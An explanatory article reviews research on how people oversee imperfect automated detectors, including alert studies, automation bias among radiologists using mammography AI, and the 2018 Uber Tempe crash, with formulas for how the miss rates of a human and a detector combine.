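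The poor tracking could have other explanations. The false-alarm group heard 72 alerts, compared with 40 for the perfect-alert group and 8 for the miss group, and the interruptions alone could have disturbed their tracking. Dixon and colleagues also raise the possibility that participants kept looking at the gauge so that they could judge the next alert faster. In that case, they may still have trusted that silence meant nothing was wrong. The slow responses are evidence against the second explanation but do not rule it out.

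### Are the two responses independent?

Each of Dixon's alerts made only one kind of error or none, so Wiczorek and colleagues' study differed in testing cues that made both kinds. Their 60 students looked for the digit 3 in a blurred grid of nine digits, shown for two seconds. Before each grid, either a red cue signalled that the 3 was present or a green cue signalled that it was absent. In two groups, the green cue was right 90% of the time, and the red cue was right either 75% or 95% of the time. In the other two groups, the red cue was right 90% of the time, and the green cue was right either 75% or 95% of the time.

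The researchers compared each person's willingness to report a target with and without cues. Compliance is how much more willing a red cue made them, and reliance is how much less willing a green cue made them. A value of zero means people ignored the cue.

Compliance was about the same whether the green cue was right 75% or 95% of the time. People relied on the green cue when the red cue was right 95% of the time, but not at all when the red cue was right 75% of the time, although the green cue was equally accurate in both groups. So the two responses are partly separate. False alarms seem to affect reliance, but misses don't seem to affect compliance, though with only 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

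People might notice false alarms more than misses, so Wiczorek and colleagues tried to make the two equally noticeable by showing a cue on every trial and telling participants after each answer whether they were right. The asymmetry remained. They suggest that people may fear overlooking a target more than reporting one that isn't there, and so stop trusting an all-clear as soon as the system seems unreliable in any way.

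These results may not apply to overseers. The tasks were hard, so people had to work through a difficult gauge or a blurred grid to reject a false alarm, whereas a driver can dismiss a box on an empty road at a glance. Dixon and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with easy-to-read gauges in which false alarms also seemed to affect both responses, but the evidence was too weak to be sure.

The participants also knew much more about misses than most overseers do. Dixon's participants knew which error to expect, and in both experiments people learned after every trial whether they had answered correctly. An overseer usually learns of a miss only by seeing the object the detector failed to mark.

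*A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, by Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, reports an experiment on people who got no such information. Sixty students tracked a moving box with a mouse while a chime told them when to check a cart in a hidden window. Across four groups, the chime's hit rate fell from 91% to 67% and its false-alarm rate from 15% to 3%. People whose chime missed a third of the carts checked unprompted no more often than the others. All groups answered about 97% of the chimes. Checking took little effort, so people had no strong reason to adjust, but the result fits the idea that overseers don't adapt to misses they never find out about.

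False alarms are not always the more damaging error either. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, had student pilots perform a tracking task while watching for aircraft on a collision course. One group of 12 had an alert with equal numbers of misses and false alarms, and another 12 had one with four false alarms for every miss. The second group detected conflicts much more accurately and tracked better. The researchers could not fully explain the difference, and the two groups were made up of different pilots in separate experiments.

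About 70% of the alerts in the second group were right, compared with 56% in Dixon's false-alarm group, so there may be a level of accuracy below which false alarms start to do more harm than good. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to rare events, where most alerts are false. In the screening example, 90% of marks are wrong, which is well outside the range either experiment tested.

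Evidence from driving videos is consistent with Dixon's. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) played beeps to licensed drivers as they watched dashcam clips. In the first experiment, every clip contained a hazard, but 20% of the clips had no beep. Drivers responded faster with the beeps, and on the clips without beeps they were no slower than in a block with no warnings. In the second experiment, half of the clips had no hazard and some of the beeps were false alarms. The beeps then gave no benefit on the clips with hazards, even for drivers whose beeps were accurate 80% of the time. False alarms may not fully explain this, because hazards were also less common and drivers already found about 93% of them.

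### Extra boxes and missing boxes

Alarms like these signal that something is wrong, but an object detector also shows where. In *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?*, de Witte, Strafforello and van Gemert (2024) asked online workers to count the animals in 30 aquarium photographs. The researchers drew the boxes themselves, starting from correct ones and altering them. In one version they doubled the number of boxes by adding wrong ones at random places, and in another they removed half the boxes from every image. About 36 people saw each version and then filled in a survey about how much they trusted the system.

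| Display | Mean counting error | Mean time per image | Trust (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes | 3.7 | 18.6 s | not measured |
| Correct boxes | 1.5 | 17.0 s | 64 |
| Boxes shifted sideways or up and down | 1.3 | 29.7 s | 63 |
| Wrong boxes added | 2.5 | 21.9 s | 29 |
| Half the boxes removed | 2.2 | 17.9 s | 24 |

Extra boxes made people slower and less accurate, since they had to inspect each one and some fooled them. Removing boxes also increased errors, but people spent about as long on each image as with all the boxes in place, so they apparently didn't search longer to make up for the missing ones. This doesn't mean they were careless, because people with no boxes took only slightly longer. People still did much better with half the boxes than with none.

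Trust fell about as much with missing boxes as with extra ones, which would be surprising if people hardly noticed misses. But these misses were easy to notice because every image had unboxed fish in plain sight next to boxed ones, and the fish were large enough to recognise. When a detector misses one faint object in a thousand images, its overseer has no such clue.

Shifting the boxes to an IoU of only 0.5 with the animals did not reduce accuracy or trust, although people took about 12 seconds longer per image. This supports the earlier point that strict matching overstates how many errors matter to people. Small dots at the centre of each animal worked better than boxes, with a mean error of 0.7, probably because overlapping boxes are confusing to count.

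### Rare objects are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without a detector. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues, in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

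The low-prevalence effect seems to arise mainly because people become less willing to call something a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they reported one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because some small studies with weak results appear to have gone unpublished.

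The rational reader made the same adjustment for an unmarked scan, where a lower chance of cancer called for stronger evidence. This adjustment reduces false alarms and increases misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer a different explanation, that people miss rare targets mainly when their attention has drifted. Both explanations could be true, but they call for different remedies, because a reader who demands too much evidence is still attending to the image.

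Experts can also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Later, six of the same 14 radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic. The clinic and the session differed in more than how common cancer was, so rarity may not explain the whole gap, although one might expect radiologists to try harder when they believed the patients were real.

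People also miss dangerous objects more often when they are rare. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, analysed data from drivers who watched road clips lasting a third of a second, with hazards in either 50% or 4% of them. When drivers got feedback after each clip, they missed hazards at least twice as often when hazards were rare, even among the quarter that other drivers had rated most dangerous. The effect was smaller without feedback, as Caruso and colleagues also found across their studies. This suggests that laboratory results may exaggerate the problem for overseers, who seldom learn at once whether they were right.

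A detector adds to the problem because it makes the objects left for the overseer to find even rarer. In the screening example, cancer is present in 0.6% of all scans but in only 0.06% of the unmarked ones. If the detector's sensitivity rose from 90% to 99%, a reader would have to search more than 15,000 unmarked scans for each remaining cancer. Most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined used a prevalence of 2% to 5%, and very few went below 1%, so it is uncertain how many of these cancers a reader would catch.

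## What radiologists do when the detector misses a tumour

Radiologists have good reason to search unmarked scans less thoroughly, but doing so harms the few patients whose tumours the detector missed. Researchers have measured this effect by taking tumours that a detector missed and comparing how many of them radiologists find with and without the detector.

### Cancers without a mark

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) followed up a British trial of R2 ImageChecker, an early tool that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. In the trial, 50 readers judged 180 cases both with and without the marks. On average, the marks made no significant difference to how many women with cancer, or how many healthy women, the readers recalled. But the tool had missed only about 16 of the trial's 60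 cancers, too few to show what readers do when it misses one. Alberdi and colleagues therefore put together 60 new cases, 30 of them with cancer. Of those 30, the tool had marked the tumour in 10, only other parts of the breast in 11, and nothing in nine.

Twenty readers who had taken part in the trial judged these cases with the tool's marks visible. The researchers didn't tell them that the tool would now miss two-thirds of the cancers instead of about a third. They recalled only 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% for readers using the tool in the trial. Either the tool's misses had misled them or the cancers were unusually hard to see. To find out which, the researchers gave the same cases to 19 other readers without any marks.

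| Cancers | Number | Recalled by readers with marks | Recalled by readers without marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour marked | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marks only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| No marks | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| All | 30 | 52% | 68% |

Both explanations were partly right. The cancers were hard to detect, since even the unaided readers missed about a third of them, but readers with marks missed many more. The gap was widest for the nine cancers with no marks at all. Of the 19 unaided readers, six recalled one of these cancers and four recalled another, but none of the 20 readers with marks recalled either. The gap for correctly marked tumours, 81% against 90%, was not statistically significant.

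Six senior readers then looked at the 30 cancers again, knowing where each tumour was. From their comments, Alberdi and colleagues concluded that six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Without those six, readers who had the detector's marks recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers, while unaided readers recalled 54%. The difference was still highly significant, although only five unmarked cancers remained.

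The researchers planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers at random. Twelve of the 20 readers with marks were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without. The rest were radiographers and breast clinicians, who were classed as less qualified in the trial. Since the better-qualified group did worse, a difference in skill probably doesn't explain the gap. Half of the cases had cancer, far more than in normal screening, but both groups saw the same cases.

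The tool's unusually poor performance is a more serious obstacle to applying the percentages to a clinic. Readers had learned to expect a fairly sensitive tool, but this one missed most cancers. A software update or a new scanner could weaken a hospital's detector in a similar way, and the readers' questionnaires suggest that radiologists might not notice. Of the ten readers who returned them, four thought the tool had missed the same share of cancers as in the trial, and five found its marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

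### The same readers with and without AI

Testing the same radiologists with and without help avoids comparing unmatched groups. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and said whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The first reading was unaided. In the other three, each X-ray came with a verdict of "Normal" or "Abnormal". The radiologists were told that an AI program had produced the verdicts, but the researchers had chosen them and made 12 of them wrong, including four that called a cancer normal. The researchers excluded one radiologist who suspected the real purpose of the study.

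Without AI, the other five radiologists missed 2.7% of the four cancers, so these tumours were easy to see. When the AI wrongly called these X-rays normal, they missed 33.0% if they believed the verdict would stay in the patient's record and 26.7% if they believed it would be deleted, a difference that could be due to chance. They missed 20.7% when the verdict would be kept and the program also drew a box around the suspicious area on X-rays it called abnormal. All three rates were significantly higher than the unaided rate, but each session had only 20 cancer readings, and the unaided rate could plausibly have been as high as 16%. A verdict of "Normal", which the experimenter also read aloud, is probably more persuasive than a missing box.

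In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while the researchers tracked their eyes. Six weeks later the readers read the same 60 with marks from a commercial detector made by Lunit, which had missed the cancer in 14 of them. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the detector to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers found to between five and six.

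Everyone read without AI first, so other differences between the two sessions may have contributed. For example, if readers were less willing to recall women in the second session, they would have missed more cancers even without the software. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the readers had little experience with AI and that the researchers tested only one company's product.

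### Searching less or dismissing more

These results fit automation bias, the habit of following a machine's output, or lack of output, against evidence the person could have seen. Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen. Readers may cut their search short when a scan has no marks, and so never look properly at the tumour. Or they may see something doubtful, notice that the tool hasn't marked it, and decide that it is harmless. The tool's makers did not intend the second use, since they designed the marks to draw attention to places a reader might overlook and left the reader to judge what was there.

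The eye-tracking results give some support to the first explanation. On scans with a cancer that the detector had missed, Taib and colleagues' readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second, down from 0.47 without AI. According to Hall, the researchers take this as a sign of reduced search effort. But the drop is only about 6%, while sensitivity fell by almost half. The lost fixations may have been the ones that would have landed on the tumour, but we can't tell that from a rate per second. *Influence of AI Decision Support* gives a better idea of where readers look.

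In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI support. They also spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, which is efficient when the detector has marked the tumour but a poor way to search when the tumour lies elsewhere.

For the second explanation, Alberdi and colleagues' figures allow a rough test. Readers with marks recalled fewer of the unmarked cancers, but they also recalled fewer of the unmarked healthy scans (6%, compared with 12% for unaided readers). This is what would happen if a blank scan made them demand more evidence before recalling anyone. Signal detection theory, the standard model of such judgments, separates that demand from a person's ability to tell cancers from healthy scans. It measures the ability as d′, the distance in standard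 deviations between the two groups of scans:

$$d' = z(\text{share of cancers recalled}) - z(\text{share of healthy scans recalled})$$

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. For unaided readers, leaving out the invisible cancers, d′ is z(54%) − z(12%), or about 1.27. If the marks had changed only how much evidence readers demanded, d′ would have stayed the same, and readers who recalled 6% of the healthy scans would have recalled about 39% of the cancers. They recalled 33%. Greater caution could account for about 15 of the 21 percentage points that readers lost, and reduced search or chance for the rest. This is a rough estimate because it rests on five cancers and two different groups of readers, but it suggests that reduced search doesn't explain the whole loss.

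In *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* (2009), Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues later split the second explanation in two. Some readers may decide to recall a woman, then change their minds when they see no mark, although the trial's rules forbade this. Others may become less cautious without noticing, because they know the tool will give a second opinion. Alberdi and colleagues also object to calling all this complacency, since readers who distrust a tool can still do worse with it. For example, working out why the tool placed each false mark takes time and attention that readers could have spent searching, and telling them to be more vigilant would do little about that.

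### Why false alarms do less damage

A false alarm, unlike a miss, gives the reader something to examine, and experienced readers are often good at rejecting false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans, with and without a commercial detector. The detector made at least one false mark on ten of the 20 scans. The table shows how often readers were certain that there was no aneurysm at a falsely marked spot.

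| Readers | Without AI | With AI's false mark |
|---|---|---|
| Residents with under a year in neuroradiology | 63% | 23% |
| Board-certified radiologists | 60% | 47% |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 63% | 63% |

Each group had only three readers, and the drop was significant only for the residents. The residents also gained the most from the detector's correct marks, with their sensitivity rising from 69% to 100%. Many readers assumed the makers had tuned the software to find nearly everything, and showed little concern about aneurysms it might have missed. This evidence suggests that even readers who could judge a mark for themselves had no particular reason to distrust a scan without marks.

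In Taib and colleagues' study, the detector wrongly marked 14 healthy scans. The share of these that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the detector put three marks on a healthy scan, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area for recall without the AI, and only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured readers, but a general reluctance to recall in the second session would have had the same effect.

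Experience doesn't always protect radiologists from an AI's mistakes. For eight healthy patients, Bernstein and colleagues' five radiologists recommended follow-up 51% of the time when unaided, and 80% to 86% of the time when the AI called the patients abnormal. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw a suggested risk category for each mammogram. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. A wrong category is harder to check than a box drawn on the image, because the reader has to assess the whole image to reject it.

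Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, found that radiologists were more sceptical of AI than of their colleagues. Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women and saw boxes drawn by a first reader, randomly either an AI or a human. When the first reader was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if the first reader was the AI. Second readers also corrected more errors when they knew who the first reader was (19.1% against 13.6%).

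Most of the advantage came from dismissing the AI's false alarms, so it provides little evidence about the AI's misses. With human and AI first readers counted together, the second readers dismissed 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) but found only 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed (38%). Scepticism also led them to dismiss 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked.

According to AuntMinnie, Taib and colleagues want vendors to put avoiding misses first, since readers can dismiss false alarms, but they don't want more marks. Their readers took a median of 25 seconds on scans with no marks and 34 seconds on scans with four or more. Lowering an existing detector's threshold would add marks, so a vendor would need a detector that is better at telling tumours from harmless spots.

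### Which tumours detectors miss

How much a radiologist can do about a tumour the detector misses depends on whether it is visible. The Radiological Society of North America's *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?* describes a 2025 study by Sung Eun Song and colleagues in which commercial AI software missed 14% of 1,097 invasive cancers. The software was more likely to miss small, low-grade tumours, tumours in dense tissue (which looks white on a mammogram, as tumours do) and tumours outside the areas where breast cancer usually appears. It missed hormone-receptor-positive cancers most often, perhaps because they tend to look subtle. HER2-positive cancers often come with calcium specks, which are easier to detect.

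Radiologists judged 62% of the tumours that the AI missed visible enough to act on. They had also missed about a third of all the tumours the AI missed. A human reader can therefore catch many of the tumours the AI misses, but these tumours are also harder than average for people to detect.

Radiologists and detectors don't miss exactly the same tumours. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 cancers that Lunit's software had missed and at least one radiologist had found with 11 that the software had found and radiologists had missed. The AI's misses were much smaller, with a median size of 9 mm against 21 mm. Fourteen radiologists who reviewed the images described calcium specks in 18% of their ratings of the AI's misses and 27% of their ratings of the human misses, but this difference was not significant.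 The comparison left out cancers that everyone had missed, so it doesn't show how often a reader and a detector miss the same tumour.

### The miss rate of the reader and detector together

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, treat the person and the computer as a single system with its own chance of failure. For cancers, the pair's miss rate is

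$$P(\text{miss}) = m\,h_1 + (1-m)\,h_2$$

where m is the detector's miss rate, h₁ is the reader's miss rate on cancers the detector missed, and h₂ is the reader's miss rate on cancers it marked.

Multiplying the two miss rates instead of using this formula gives the wrong combined rate for the readers in these studies. If the detector misses 10% of cancers and an unaided reader misses 16%, multiplying gives a combined miss rate of 1.6%. This assumes that h₂ is zero, so that readers never dismiss a correct mark, and that h₁ is 16%, so that readers find the detector's misses as easily as any other cancer. Neither assumption holds for these readers.

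The second assumption would fail even if the reader never saw the detector's marks, because some cancers are hard for both. Suppose 80 of every 100 cancers are easy, and the reader and the detector each miss 5% of those. The other 20 are hard, and each misses 60% of them. Overall, each misses 16%. They both miss the same cancer in 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.6², or 7.4%, of cases, nearly three times the 2.6% obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates. The reader misses 46% of the cancers that the detector misses, because most of those are hard.

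Marks can then raise h₁ further by changing how the reader searches and judges. The table compares how often readers missed cancers that the detector had also missed. In Sossavi and colleagues' study, the cancers had instead been missed by a first reader, either a human or an AI.

| Study | Cancers | Reader's miss rate without help | Reader's miss rate with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues, mammograms | 20 | 43% | 61% |
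| Bernstein and colleagues, chest X-rays | 4 | 3% | 21% to 33% |
| Taib and colleagues, mammograms | 14 | 29% | 61% |
| Sossavi and colleagues, mammograms | 52 missed first readings | not measured | 62% |

The three mammography studies probably produced nearly identical figures by coincidence, since the researchers chose their cancers in different ways. But in each study, readers with help missed more than half of the cancers overlooked at first.

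Sossavi and colleagues' counts are complete enough to fill in the whole formula. First readers missed 52 of 368 cancers, so m is 14.1%. Second readers then missed 32 of those 52, so h₁ is 61.5%, and dismissed 13 of the 316 that the first reader had found, so h₂ is 4.1%. The pair's miss rate is

$$0.141 \times 0.615 + 0.859 \times 0.041 = 0.122$$

or 12.2%. The human first readers missed 15.7% of cancers on average. Had second readers been equally good and their errors independent, multiplying would have given 2.2%, less than a fifth of the real figure. Adding a second reader lowered the miss rate by about two percentage points, not the 12 that multiplication promises.

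A detector can still help overall even if it makes readers worse on the cancers it misses, provided its marks rescue enough of the others. If an unaided reader would miss a share r₁ of the cancers the detector misses and r₂ of those it marks, the detector reduces the total number of misses when

$$(1-m)(r_2-h_2) > m\,(h_1-r_1)$$

In the screening example, the detector marks 54 of 60 cancers. With Taib and colleagues' rates, a reader would miss about 1.7 of the six unmarked cancers unaided and about 3.7 with the detector. The detector therefore leads to about two more misses among the unmarked cancers, but it increases the total found if its marks help the reader catch more than two of the other 54 that they would otherwise miss. This threshold is fairly low, since a reader who would miss 10% of those 54 unaided could catch five or six more with the marks.

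If the detector's sensitivity fell to 50%, it would leave 30 cancers unmarked, and at the same rates readers would miss almost ten more of these than they would unaided. To make up for that, the marks would have to help readers find ten of the other 30 that they would otherwise have missed, and most readers would have missed fewer than ten of those unaided. The real loss would probably be smaller, because a weaker detector also misses easier cancers, which readers are better at finding, but a detector that helps at 90% sensitivity could still do harm at 50%.

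### The effect on a whole screening programme

The largest test of the overall balance is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. The AI scored each woman's risk, which determined whether one or two radiologists read her scan, and marked suspicious findings for them (Lund University, *AI support in breast cancer screening*). With AI support, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

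*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (82 cancers against 93). The ratio is 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so AI support may have changed the rate by anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The upper end of that range is within the 20% increase that the researchers had set as their limit. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

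If the AI had made radiologists miss many more cancers, with nothing to offset those misses, interval cancers would have increased, and there was no sign of that in MASAI. Part of the reason is that a good detector leaves few cancers unmarked, while the reader studies deliberately selected such cases. The trial can't show how many unmarked tumours radiologists would have found without AI. A tumour that the AI scores as low-risk is also easier to miss under this arrangement, because only one radiologist may read the scan and there is no mark on it.

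The gain in sensitivity also looks larger than the drop in harmful misses. Based on the percentages, screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Some of the other 65 or so would probably have been found at a later screening, and others may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm.

Other evidence on modern AI is also fairly encouraging. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane cites a July 2026 study in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. He also notes that American hospitals widely adopted the older computer-aided tools, but later studies of hundreds of thousands of women didn't find the expected benefit.

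Some readers can also do worse with the marks even when the average doesn't change. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the British trial in which marks had made no significant difference overall. For the 44 weaker readers, the marks raised sensitivity on 45 fairly easy cancers by 1.6 percentage points. For the six best readers, they lowered sensitivity on 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 points. The second figure is uncertain because the researchers chose the groups of readers and cancers after seeing the data, and six readers is a small group. If it is right, a hospital that gave such a tool to its best readers could miss some of the difficult cancers that only they would have found.

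Alberdi and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that an aid can lower the average patient's risk while raising it for a particular group. Women with dense breasts are an obvious concern, because detectors miss more of their tumours. In the MASAI trial, though, the gain in sensitivity was consistent across breast densities and ages.

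## What drivers and safety operators do when the detector misses a road user

A radiologist who is unsure about an unmarked scan can look at it again. The readers in Taib and colleagues' eye-tracking study spent a median of 25 seconds on each scan without marks. A car travels 347 metres in that time at 50 km/h and 764 metres at 110 km/h. A driver who has to make up for a detector's miss has a few seconds at most, and spends part of that time working out whether the detector has missed anything.

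### How long a driver has to act

Rearranging the earlier braking formula gives the distance d that a car needs to stop from speed v at deceleration a, where t is now the time the driver takes to notice the hazard, decide to act and press the brake:

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Police in Tempe, Arizona, measured a deceleration of about 9 m/s² for a Volvo SUV on a dry road, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). At that rate, a car travels 11 metres while braking to a stop from 50 km/h and 52 metres from 110 km/h. The table adds the distance the car covers before the driver brakes.

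| Time before braking starts | Distance to stop from 50 km/h | Distance to stop from 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 32 m | 98 m |
| 3 s | 52 m | 143 m |
| 5 s | 80 m | 205 m |

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. A driver who brakes after 1.5 seconds stops with 8 metres to spare. A driver who needs 3 seconds to react hits the pedestrian at full speed.

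Someone supervising an automated car has a further problem. A car that has missed a pedestrian keeps going, but so does a car that has detected the pedestrian and doesn't need to brake yet. The driver can tell them apart only at the point where the car should have started to slow down. If the car normally brakes at a deceleration a_car, and the driver can brake at a_max, the time between that point and the last moment when full braking still works is

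$$t = \frac{v}{2}\left(\frac{1}{a_{car}} - \frac{1}{a_{max}}\right)$$

For a car that normally brakes at 3 m/s², this gives the driver 1.5 seconds at 50 km/h and 3.4 seconds at 110 km/h. If the car normally brakes at 4 m/s², the driver has only 1.0 and 2.1 seconds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react therefore has no time to spare at 50 km/h, even in the car that brakes more gently. The driver could instead brake without waiting to see whether the car will, but would then often brake for people the car had detected and would have stopped for. A system that brakes early and gently is easier to supervise, because the driver can see sooner that it has failed to slow down.

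### What the test car's sensors registered in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed a woman in Tempe. She was pushing a bicycle across a street-lit road where there was no crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 70 km/h, with a safety operator behind the wheel. The NTSB reconstructed what the system registered.

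| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and travelling along the next lane |
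| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path; the system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the system holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |

The radar first picked her up when she was 107 metres away, and the system tracked her until the crash. But each time its classification changed, the system discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It needed at least two positions to work out which way an object was moving, so for a new object it used a default based on the class. It assumed that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would travel along that lane, and that unknown objects would stay where they were. The system therefore never used her steady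 walk across the road to predict that she would cross in front of the car.

The system had no default for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk either. It could still have predicted her path from her movement if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

A screen showing the system's detections would have shown something at the pedestrian's position for more than five seconds, so this was not a simple miss. Under a strict evaluation, it might still count as a miss for the pedestrian class and a false alarm for the vehicle class, because the label was wrong. But for the operator, the result was much the same as if the sensors had never registered her. The car kept its speed, and no warning sounded until 0.2 seconds before impact.

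### How a guard against false alarms delayed the brakes

Just before the crash, Uber's system held back braking for one second. Uber had designed it to do this whenever it detected an emergency, so that the system could check the hazard and the operator could take over. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s², or for increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s² per second. It told the NTSB that it added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause the car to make extreme manoeuvres.

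A delay like this acts as a time threshold. It prevents false alarms that disappear within a second from triggering the brakes, but it also delays braking in every real emergency by a second, during which this car travelled about 19 metres. The delay applied only when the car needed to brake hard, which is when a second matters most.

After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever the test system was driving, because the two radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands.

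The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the delay raised the impact speed. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the emergency began, and it hit her at 63 km/h. If it had braked at once, within the system's own limits, it would still have hit her at about 56 km/h, because the system could build up its braking only slowly. After the crash, Uber let the braking build up four times as fast. With that change, no delay and the same 7 m/s² maximum, the impact speed would have been about 37 km/h. The limit on abrupt braking therefore probably raised the impact speed more than the delay did.

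Even modest slowing might have saved the pedestrian by giving her time to get out of the way. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking, which would have started 1.4 seconds before impact, for 20 variations of how she might have walked. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

The mistake began earlier, when the system lost its tracking history. Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which kept that history and accounted for people crossing anywhere. In the simulation, the system classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Uber also removed the one-second delay and told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, though by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h.

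Uber's design makes more sense if we assume that the operator would catch whatever the system did not brake for. Under the threshold rule, the system can reasonably miss more hazards if the operator is reliable. Suppose that hitting someone is as bad as 10,000 needless emergency stops. If the operator catches all but one in 1,000 of the hazards left to them, leaving them a hazard is as bad on average as 10 needless stops, and the system should brake when the chance of a real hazard is above 1/(1 + 10), or 9%. If the operator misses a third of those hazards, leaving them one is as bad on average as about 3,300 needless stops, and the system should brake when the chance is above 0.03%. Designers who overestimate the operator will therefore set the threshold much too high.

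### The operator's attention

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, which she had put at the bottom of the centre console. A camera in the car showed her looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. In about the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, for up to 6.9 seconds at a time. Her last glance began 6 seconds before impact and ended about 1 second before it. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian and braked 0.7 seconds after.

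Investigators found that she could have seen the pedestrian, because the street lights were bright enough and nothing blocked the view. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds. An operator who first waited to see whether the car would slow down would have had less time. Braking at a normal 3 m/s², the car would have started to slow down about 3.3 seconds before impact, leaving the operator 1.3 seconds before the investigators' cut-off. The formula above gives about a second more, because the investigators' figure is more cautious.

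The NTSB named the safety operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and called it a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor an automated system less well than they should, usually because it rarely fails. This is an extreme form of reliance. Nearly every time she looked away, nothing happened. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times altogether.

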